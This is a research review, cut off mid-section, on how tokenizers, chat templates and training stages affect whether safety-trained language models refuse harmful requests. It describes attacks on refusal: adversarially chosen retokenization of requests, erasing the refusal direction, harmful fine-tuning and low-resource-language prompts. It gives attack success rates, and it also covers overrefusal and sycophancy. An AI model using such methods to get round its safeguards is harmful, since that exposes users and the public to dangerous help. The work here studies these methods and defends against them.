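# How architecture and input formatting affect the robustness of safety training in language models

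## How a chat model is built and where refusal training acts

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting one small piece at a time. Training sets the values of a model's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Part of this training, usually called safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and to follow its developer's other rules.

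Developers also make many design decisions without refusal in mind. They choose how to split text into pieces, how to mark who wrote each message, how much of the preceding text each layer can use, and how much of the network runs for each piece, mostly for reasons of cost, speed or convenience. Experiments have found that such choices change how easily a model's refusals break down.

Refusal is a pattern a language model learns in the same weights that produce all its other output. The model has no separate component that inspects requests and permits or blocks them, though some companies add outside filters as separate programs. The examples that taught the model to refuse were all processed with one way of splitting text, one message format and one arrangement of layers. An input that passes through these parts in an unfamiliar way can fail to trigger refusal, and later changes to the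 parts can damage the learned pattern. Robustness of alignment means how well safe behaviour learned in training survives unusual inputs, further training or changes to the model.

### From text to first word

This section uses the message "How do I kill a Python process?" as its example. It is an ordinary question about stopping a computer program, but it contains "kill", a word common in requests a model should refuse. The example model is Olmo 3, from a family that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data and intermediate versions (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Stronger models have since been released, but the leading companies publish little about the internals of theirs, so most of the evidence on this subject comes from open models of roughly this size.

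Before the model reads a message, software wraps it in a chat template made of fixed text and control tokens. A control token is a reserved vocabulary item that ordinary text should not produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as carrying structure rather than linguistic content. For the Python question, a typical template adds a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, directly after which the reply starts. Researchers call the template tokens between the request and the reply post-instruction tokens. They are usually the same whatever the user asked.

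Some of these markers are role tags, which label text as system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that everything reaches the model as one continuous stream of tokens. Only the tags formally separate an operator's rule from the text of a stranger's web page. Each developer designs its own set of tags. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different turn markers for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and notes that Gemma 2's template has no system role. Because of this, the experimenters had to run Gemma 2 without the system prompt they gave the other two models, which asked for safe answers.

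Next, a tokenizer splits the wrapped text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary with its own number. The Python question probably becomes eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, but the tokenizer would break a rarer word into fragments. Other token sequences could spell the same sentence, and the one the tokenizer normally produces is called the canonical tokenization. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept the tokenizer from OLMo 2, which derives from OpenAI's cl100k.

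Inside the model each token number picks out a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every position in the text carries such a vector upward through the layers, and this running vector is called the residual stream, because each layer adds to it and does not replace it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer computes

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

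where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$.

The attention term moves information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones. It consists of many attention heads, each of which selects the earlier tokens it takes information from. The vector at "kill" cannot reflect which sense of the word applies, because "Python process" comes later in the message. Later positions can combine the words. The last post-instruction token can draw on the whole message, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from that position. Much of the later evidence about templates stems from this arrangement.

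In three of every four Olmo layers, a token can attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. In the remaining layers, which always include the last, it can attend to the whole text. Attention over long texts takes a lot of computation, and Ettinger and colleagues say they limited it to make training on long sequences scalable and to keep the computation needed to run the model manageable. The window makes no difference for a seven-word question, but in a long conversation most layers lose direct access to a system message at the start.

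The feed-forward term (FFN) then processes each position separately. Olmo 3 is a dense model, so every token passes through the same feed-forward network. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) explain in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that a mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with parallel subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. The model can therefore hold many more weights than it uses for any single token, and a harmful request and a harmless one may pass through partly different experts.

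After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every vocabulary item, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(o_k)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

where $o_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, under sampling settings that the operator chooses, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A helpful answer to the Python question might begin with "To" or "You". Refusals tend to begin otherwise. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 refusals collected from the model Qwen2.5-Omni opened with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I".

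### Training a model to refuse

Pretraining first teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text (about 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3). The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Post-training then trains it to answer and to refuse, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies, including refusals.

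Preference training follows. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to score replies, then trains the chat model to produce replies that score highly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as bypassing that scoring model. DPO trains the chat model directly on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks where a fixed rule can verify the answer, such as mathematics.

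The stages teach the model different things. In a small study of refusal in the Hausa language, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), supervised examples taught the model how to word a refusal and DPO taught it when to refuse. After DPO, the model still refused every harmful test request and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, the category the Python question belongs to. But 94 to 95% of its refusals were now in poor Hausa, because DPO rewards the model for choosing the better of two replies, not for writing well.

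Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 through its stages on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. They counted the share of answers that gave harmful help:

| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
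| Final Instruct model | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all of the measured safety improvement came during training on supervised examples. DPO then raised the unsafe rate, and the final round of reinforcement learning did not bring it back to its lowest level on either test. The stages differ in both data and method, so the table cannot show which of these caused the changes.

Post-training is small compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, most of them for skills such as chat, mathematics and precise instruction-following. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, contributes 10,957 of the supervised examples, or about half a percent. Post-training data also varies less in format. Pretraining text comes in the many formats found on the web, while post-training examples normally go through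 a single piece of software that applies the same template, role tags and canonical tokenization to every one. Other formats are therefore left out even if nobody decides to exclude them.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the best-known account of why this narrowness matters. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in places that safety training never visited. On an input from such a place the model can still understand the request and carry it out, but nothing has taught it to refuse there. They called this mismatched generalization. (Their other proposed failure, competing objectives, concerns requests that set helpfulness against safety, and has less to do with architecture.)

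Wei and colleagues based their diagnosis on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which refused plain harmful requests but answered some of the same requests in an unusual encoding that they could still read. Both models are now old, and the diagnosis was inferred, because outsiders could not inspect the models' training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still applies it to models trained by reinforcement learning, and adds that limited safety data makes overfitting to training patterns more likely. Wei and colleagues also warned that scale alone might worsen the problem, since a larger model gains more abilities for safety training to cover.

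Mismatched generalization partly explains how architecture and input formatting affect the robustness of safety training. The tokenizer determines which possible token sequences are normal, and the template determines what the start of a reply looks like. By choosing them, a developer also determines which inputs safety training covers, usually without meaning to.

### Shallow alignment

Refusal happens mostly at the very beginning of a reply, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To check whether such openings were more than a habit of phrasing, they tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its reply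 had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training could produce refusals just by teaching them to start one.

To see whether it had done just that, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with its base model token by token along harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

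$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ the reply up to token $k$. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. This pattern is called shallow safety alignment. As a result, a reply that doesn't open with a refusal continues much as it would have without safety training.

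Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusal training acts mainly on the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues note that people who write example refusals start them at the first word. Hardly anyone writes a reply that helps for two sentences and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. Suppose that beyond some position the base model already gives the correct next token of a refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Then the gradient of its predictions there, which training uses to adjust the weights, has size at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for some constant $C$. When $\epsilon$ is tiny, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to training, so learning is concentrated at the start.

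The theorem requires near-certain next-token predictions, which real models do not make. Lyu and colleagues found that next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rise sharply after the opening and then level off, and they consider values around 0.5 high for ordinary prose. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound no longer restricts anything, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern, based on training signals that weaken over the course of the reply.

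Shallowness results from how developers train models, and they can train them differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write a short assessment of the conversation before it decides whether to answer or refuse. The divergence that training produces then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

### The refusal direction

Inside the network, refusal also turns out to be surprisingly compact. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran sets of harmful and harmless instructions through chat models and recorded the residual stream at the post-instruction tokens. For each layer $l$ and token position $i$ they averaged the vectors of each set and subtracted:

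$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the residual stream for instruction $t$. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving candidate vectors that point from "harmless" towards "harmful". The researchers chose the one with the strongest effect on refusal as the model's refusal direction.

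A difference in averages might accompany refusal without causing it. The same problem applies to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear classifier is enough to separate harmful from harmless content cleanly, using activations at the assistant-header tokens, which open the assistant's turn. This shows that the information is present there, but testing whether the model uses it requires ablation, which means switching a component off and observing what changes. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction from the residual stream largely stopped 13 open chat models, the biggest with 72 billion weights, from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

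Later work qualifies the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different types, along with a large component that they share. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation may also produce a vector that has no meaning within the model. RWKV, a model with a recurrent design, produced nonsense after ablation. Because an incoherent model also stops refusing, experimenters need to distinguish a loss of refusal from a loss of coherence.

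Where does the direction come from? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for it in successive versions of a small model, OLMo 2 1B. Removing it made next to no difference in the base model, which hardly refused anyway. From supervised fine-tuning onwards it controlled refusal. The proposed mechanism starts at the first word. When training pushes the model to open a reply with token $r$, the gradient at the last layer is

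$$g = -w_r + Wp$$

with $w_r$ the output vector of that token, $W$ the matrix of all such vectors and $p$ the model's current probabilities. If every refusal in the data opens with the same word, every example contributes the same $-w_r$, and the changes pile up along one line. Labunets then fine-tuned the model on refusals with up to sixteen different openings. The resulting activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction did less damage. This is one model with a billion weights, tested against the removal of one vector only, but it ties the refusal direction to shallow alignment: both may trace back to the stock phrases at the start of refusals.

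The training objective also influences a model's refusal direction, along with the wording of the data. For each of three models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), training with three different objectives produced refusal directions that pointed different ways.

### Measuring whether refusal survives

Two kinds of disruption can defeat a trained refusal. An unusual input leaves the weights alone and reaches them in a form that safety training did not cover. Further training changes the weights themselves, often for an innocent purpose such as teaching the model a company's product range. The standard measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing:

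$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the reply $y_i$ gives the harmful help requested in $x_i$, and 0 otherwise. Some researchers use the term only for deliberately hostile inputs; Qi and colleagues call the same fraction a harmfulness rate when there is no attack.

With thousands of replies to label, the judge that reads each one and supplies $h$ is usually another language model rather than a person. Marbut and colleagues had GPT-4o sort replies into refusals, full responses and non-responses (incoherent or irrelevant text). On a sample of 750 replies, it agreed with six human raters 85% of the time, which is good enough to be useful but leaves small differences in doubt. When a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can contain harmful help even if the final answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore score the two separately, and they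 stress that any such rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the mode the model runs in and the sampling settings.

To test an unusual input or setting, the experimenter holds the weights fixed and compares the rate of unsafe answers under usual and altered conditions. Latif and colleagues did this with Qwen3, a family of models with a switch that turns written-out reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes they tested, including from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-weight model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-weight model. The switch changes the format but also makes the model write a good deal of text before it answers, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

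To test the effect of further training, experimenters keep the requests and template fixed and measure refusal before and after. Refusal can change abruptly. Qi and colleagues report that one chat model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps on harmful examples, and they cite earlier findings that even harmless training data can weaken refusal. A good score before further training guarantees little about the score afterward. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), six versions of a model that had received different data late in pretraining refused at closely matched rates after supervised fine-tuning. Their refusal rates diverged after all six went through the same DPO recipe.

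## How splitting text into tokens affects refusal

Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer. For example, OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and Pythia uses GPT-NeoX-20B's (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025, *TokSuite*). Safety training then covers only that tokenizer's usual way of splitting a text, and whether refusal carries over to other splits depends on what the model happens to learn.

### Why one text has many tokenizations

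Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by frequency. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text into a new symbol, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as single tokens, but the shorter pieces they were built from normally stay in the vocabulary, so the same word can be one token or several.

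The word "process" in the Python question has seven letters, with six gaps between them, and a segmentation either cuts at a given gap or doesn't. If every substring of the word is in the vocabulary, there are $2^6 = 64$ segmentations, from the whole word to seven single letters. The question's seven words have 17 such gaps in total, so under the same assumption the same text can be split in $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ ways. The actual number depends on which substrings the vocabulary contains, but it grows exponentially with the length of the text.

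In symbols, the valid tokenizations of a text $x$ are

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, t \in V^* : \mathrm{decode}(t) = x \,\}$$

where $V^*$ is the set of all sequences of vocabulary items. The tokenizer always picks the same member of this set, the canonical tokenization. Retokenization means encoding the text as a different member. On a screen the two look identical, but the model receives different numbers.

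People who type into a chat window never cause non-canonical tokenization, because the software tokenizes their text for them. Someone can cause it deliberately by passing token IDs directly to the model, which anyone running an open model can do. Developers can also cause it by accident. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, point out that some teams prune a vocabulary after pretraining or swap the tokenizer to serve a new language. The same text then splits into different tokens from the ones the model learned from.

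### How meaning survives

Models can mostly read non-canonical token sequences, even though they are trained almost entirely on canonical ones. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) summarises earlier research on why. If "process" is split into "pro" and "cess", attention in the first few layers combines the pieces at the position of the last one. Feed-forward layers then produce a vector there close to the one the word would have had as a single token. Models seem to learn this from ordinary text, in which rare words are already split into several tokens. The hidden layers can recover words even when the input is split into single letters.

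Wolf and colleagues measured how complete this repair is, using the base version of OLMo-2-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They fixed a continuation $y^*$ for each sentence and computed the model's loss on it,

$$f(t) = -\log \pi(y^* \mid t)$$

where $t$ is the tokenization of the sentence. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat makes the continuation about 2.7 times less probable. In twenty sentences they tried every place where the vocabulary allows one token to become two, 526 splits in all. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, which cuts the continuation's probability by about a tenth, and 39.2% of the splits lowered the loss. The worst, "river" into "riv" and "er", raised it by 4.02 nats, a factor of more than fifty.

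It is hard to predict which splits will do damage. The sentence a split came from explained 17.9% of the variation in its effect. Adding seven properties of the split, such as how rare the token was and where it was cut, raised this to only 21.0%.

The researchers then applied up to twenty random splits in sequence to each of sixteen sentences, repeating the process fifty times per sentence. The loss rose with the number of splits in every sentence, but at very different rates. A rise common to all sentences accounted for 36% of the variance, differences between sentences for 43%, and the particular splits for 21%. Each further split tended to raise the loss more than the previous one in nine sentences and less in four. A developer who checks a handful of sentences therefore learns little about the rest. Test results for a base model do not apply to its chat version either. Supervised fine-tuning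 changed which positions were sensitive in all three model families that Wolf and colleagues examined, and Olmo 3 kept only about a tenth of its earlier pattern.

### What happens to the refusal signal

Splitting the text of a harmful request into different tokens can make a safety-trained model less likely to refuse it, even when the model still understands the request. This is an unusually pure case of mismatched generalization, since the text is identical and only its encoding falls outside safety training.

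To see what changes inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on the chat version of OLMo-2-7B, both at the last post-instruction token. The first separates harmful from benign requests. They call it a refusal probe because earlier research found that this position encodes refusal rather than harmfulness. The second sorts harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud or misinformation. They trained both probes on canonically tokenized text and applied them unchanged to retokenized versions of 63 other harmful requests. Some of these tokenizations came from a search for ones that defeat refusal. The others were random, with the same number of added tokens.

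| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, equal depth | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarially chosen | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random retokenization weakens both the refusal signal and the topic signal. Adversarial retokenization lowers the refusal probe's score by a further 29 points, so the probe labels most harmful requests as benign, but the topic remains as readable as under random retokenization. (Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%.) The model's internal state still reflects what the request is about, but it has largely lost the signal that normally precedes a refusal.

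The rest of the refusal mechanism still appears to work. The researchers took 80 retokenized requests that the model had answered and added its refusal direction back into the residual stream. The model then refused 79% of them, while adding a random direction of the same size produced no refusals. At this strength, the refusal direction also made the model refuse 55% of benign requests, so the intervention is useful for diagnosis but not as a defence. The researchers ran the probes and this intervention on only one model.

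### Retokenizing the prompt or the reply

An obvious remedy is to include retokenized text in training. Wolf and colleagues proved two propositions about which text it should be.

The first concerns text the model has to predict. Let $X$ be a text and $T$ a tokenization of it, drawn at random from a distribution $q$. Each token sequence spells exactly one text, so the probability of $T$ is the probability of the text times the probability of that way of splitting it. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

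$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(T)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q(\cdot \mid X))] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid X))\big]$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the text itself. The last term measures how far the model's own distribution over tokenizations is from $q$, and training can bring it to zero. The middle term is the entropy of the random splitting, which training cannot reduce. If the trainer picks one of the 64 segmentations of "process" uniformly at random, the splitting adds $\log 64 \approx 4.16$ nats to even a perfect model's loss on that word. With canonical tokenization, this term is zero. Retokenizing the target therefore raises the minimum loss, and a model that reaches this minimum writes in randomly split tokens itself.

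The second proposition covers a retokenized prompt $t^Z$, made from the prompt text $Z$, followed by a reply $X$ in its canonical tokenization $t_c(X)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(t_c(X) \mid t^Z)] = H(X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu(\cdot \mid Z) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid t^Z))\big] + \mathbb{E}[-\log P(t_c(X) \mid X, t^Z)]$$

Here $\mu$ is the true distribution of replies. The first term is the uncertainty about the reply that remains given the prompt. The second is the loss from giving replies the wrong probabilities, and the third is the loss from putting probability on non-canonical spellings of the reply. A model can reduce the second and third terms to zero, so the minimum is $H(X \mid Z)$, exactly as in ordinary training. Splitting the prompt differently does not raise the minimum, because the split depends only on the prompt's text and carries no information about the reply.

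Experiments were consistent with the first proposition. When the researchers retokenized replies as well as prompts, the three most heavily retokenized models wrote between 42% and 92% of their tokens in non-canonical form. When they retokenized only the prompts, the figure stayed below 0.1%. The second proposition is about the best attainable model, so it doesn't guarantee that a short round of fine-tuning will reach that optimum or leave the model's other abilities unchanged.

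### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues built on this result with a training method that uses two copies of the chat model. The reference copy stays frozen and receives each prompt in canonical form. The student copy receives retokenized versions of the same prompt, and training penalises it for behaving differently from the reference. The method needs no human-written refusals, since the reference already refuses harmful requests in canonical form.

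In the output-based version, the reference writes a reply $y$, and the penalty compares the two models' predictions at each token of it:

$$D(t_c, t_i) = \sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t_i, y_{<j})\big)$$

where $t_c$ is the canonical prompt and $t_i$ a retokenized one. The other main version compares the residual streams of the two models at the last token before the reply.

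Training took 700 steps on 5,600 prompts, of which 1,547 were harmful. The harmful prompts came from a pool of 320 requests, each used about five times. Each prompt came with eight random retokenizations, which averaged 3.6 times as many tokens as the original. Retokenization left the chat template's control tokens unchanged. The next table gives attack success rates on 200 new harmful requests, with tokenizations chosen anew against each model. It also gives the refusal rate on 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, like the Python question.

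| Fine-tuning of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success rate | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| On its own replies, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Output consistency, benign prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Output consistency, benign and harmful prompts | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Residual-stream consistency, benign and harmful prompts | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Both versions bring the attack success rate close to zero without increasing refusals of harmless questions. The difference between them is within the variation across repeated training runs. How finely the prompts were split also mattered. When the retokenized prompts were only 1.28 times as long as the originals, output consistency left the attack success rate at 16.5%. The judge was the model Llama Guard 3. A second judge gave lower rates throughout, such as 13.0% instead of 32.5% for the model in the second row.

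Training on benign prompts alone barely helped, lowering the rate from 40.0% to 31.5%. It partly generalised to harmful prompts, moving their retokenized versions about three quarters of the way towards their canonical counterparts in the final layer. Yet the refusal probe still classified only 33.3% of adversarially retokenized requests as harmful, against 31.7% before training. This is probably because the reference model hardly ever refuses a benign prompt, so a student can match it without carrying the refusal signal over to retokenized text. When the training mixture also included harmful prompts, the original probe classified 92.1% of these requests as harmful after output training and 98.4% after residual-stream training. Training on harmful prompts alone also failed, because the model then refused 46.5% of ordinary benign instructions.

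The cost in accuracy varied a great deal between models. These are the changes after output-based training, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction-following (IFEval):

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

On OLMo-2-7B, fine-tuning on canonical prompts alone lowered scores by 2.0, 4.2 and 6.7 points, so retokenization may not have caused most of the loss there. The two smaller models lost much more, and the residual-stream version lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 54 points. After output-based training, Llama also refused 19% of a set of harmless questions, up from 6%.

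The training also protected against some other disturbances. Random misspellings weakened the untrained OLMo model's refusals but had almost no effect on either trained version. However, output-based training made OLMo-2-7B and Gemma more vulnerable to an attack that adds text to the request. Only the residual-stream version helped against that attack on all three models. A developer who adopted the method based on the retokenization results alone could therefore make a model less safe overall.

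Retokenized copies are also a poor substitute for new prompts. Wolf and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on an eighth of the prompts, with eight times as many retokenizations of each. When replies were sampled at random, attacks on the model succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% after training on the full set. A version of the training that compared residual streams along the whole reply did not have this weakness.

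### Differences between languages

Earlier research on English had found that chat models lose little accuracy on retokenized text. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages on six sets of questions. With random retokenization, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 24% of its accuracy on average, Qwen3-8B 11% and Gemma 3 12B 10%. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. Retokenized text is usually longer, but most of the loss remained when the researchers used only retokenizations of nearly the same length as the original. They left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost letter by letter.

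They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on retokenized English questions, which they describe as an effective remedy, but the relative loss in accuracy from retokenization was 8.5% before and 8.6% after. Accuracy on retokenized text rose from 71.8% to 74.8% in the best case, and accuracy on canonical text rose just as much. When Wolf and colleagues used a similar scheme on their mixture of benign and harmful prompts, the attack success rate was 20.0%, compared with 49.0% for a model trained on the same prompts in canonical form only. The content of the retokenized examples seems to matter at least as much as the retokenizing.

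Ghosh and Jyothi did not test refusal, but other researchers have found that models refuse harmful requests much less often in languages with little text on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three chat models translated requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages such as Swahili and Khmer.

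Languages that are rare in a tokenizer's training text get few tokens of their own, so their words are split into many pieces, which may affect refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) names this fragmentation as a possible confounder, especially in Amharic.

 

In Aziz and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic, while Gemma 2 9B refused 72.7%. Amharic alone evidently doesn't prevent a model from refusing, but the two models differ in both training data and tokenizer, so either or both could explain the gap.

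Aziz and colleagues located the failure. They took the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the ten widely used languages and applied it to the others. It still separated the two well in most low-resource languages, but harmful requests scored lower, closer to the range in which the models answer. Adding the direction back restored many refusals, much as it did for retokenized English. The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to decide when to add or remove it. On average, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Both sets of experiments are consistent with a weakened harmfulness signal and a refusal mechanism that still works, but they don't establish that fragmentation is the cause in both.

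Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, claim that splitting words into more tokens increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts. They tested six models in 38 languages, and in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with the number of tokens per word. Their main evidence for causation is Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. It chose the sycophantic answer 19.5% of the time in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, but 56.8% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. However, Sarvam-M's tokenizer and training data are both suited to Indian languages, and Shah and colleagues credit the training data in one passage and the tokenizer in another. The result is a correlation, and it concerns a choice between two prepared answers, not refusal.

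*IndicSafe* (2026) offers weak evidence that points the other way. It reports that two tokenizers could represent all of its test prompts in 12 languages, and concludes that script coverage does not explain the differences in safety. But those tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, whereas the models tested included Mistral, Qwen and Llama. A tokenizer can also cover a script completely and still split its words into many pieces.

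### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion weights each, with different tokenizers but the same architecture, the same data mixture and matching starting values. They asked the models simple questions in five languages, with and without everyday variations such as typos, missing accents and unusual formatting. These variations caused an average relative loss of accuracy of 17% to 27%, depending on the tokenizer. The most robust model used TokenMonster, whose vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes from English text alone. The researchers suspect that it helps to give the same word the same tokens regardless of capitals and spacing. Making the model larger changed little. With one tokenizer, the loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion weights, and 22% at seven billion.

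All the models in this comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens saw more text, up to 471 gigabytes compared with 100 for the model that reads single bytes. Results from four other models, trained on equal amounts of text, suggest that the extra text does not explain the differences in robustness.

Larger comparisons measure how well models predict text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) stresses that such comparisons need a measure that does not favour one tokenizer. Loss per token is unsuitable because one tokenizer's tokens may be longer than another's. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead uses bits per byte, across 123 models and 54 tokenizers. Changing the tokenizer affected results in every language more than changing the random starting point did, and the effect was largest in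 languages with little training data. *TokEval* (2026) compares 46 tokenizer configurations in models with 1.27 billion weights.

None of these experiments tests refusal. Altıntaş and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to base models without safety training. No study found so far isolates the tokenizer's effect on refusal. The evidence that tokenization matters for refusal comes from changing the tokens fed to a finished model, not from training models with different tokenizers.

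### Byte-level models

A more radical option is to drop the learned vocabulary and have the model read text as the bytes that computers store. Each string then has only one possible input sequence, so it cannot be retokenized. However, the sequences are longer. Of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, the byte-level one, ByT5, needed the most tokens per word.

The ByT5 model lost 4% of its accuracy to English spelling errors, compared with an average of 11%, but its overall loss of 22% was no better than that of several models with ordinary tokenizers. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model with seven billion weights solved fewer unaltered programming tasks than a model with a tokenizer, but held up better when the prompts changed, especially in their spacing and indentation. Developers can also make a byte-level model from an existing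 model instead of training one from scratch. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports that a byte-level student trained to match an existing model's output probabilities gains resistance to character-level noise.

These tests measure accuracy, and we found no safety tests of byte-level chat models. Removing the tokenizer would prevent familiar text from being split into unfamiliar tokens, but misspellings, rare languages and odd formatting would still produce byte sequences that the safety training examples never contained.

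## Why refusal depends on the chat template's tokens

Retokenizing the user's request leaves the chat template unchanged, but Wolf and colleagues found that the refusal signal was then missing at the last template token, just before the reply begins. Other experiments also suggest that refusal depends on the template's few tokens, although they are identical in every conversation.

### How a fixed string can hold a decision

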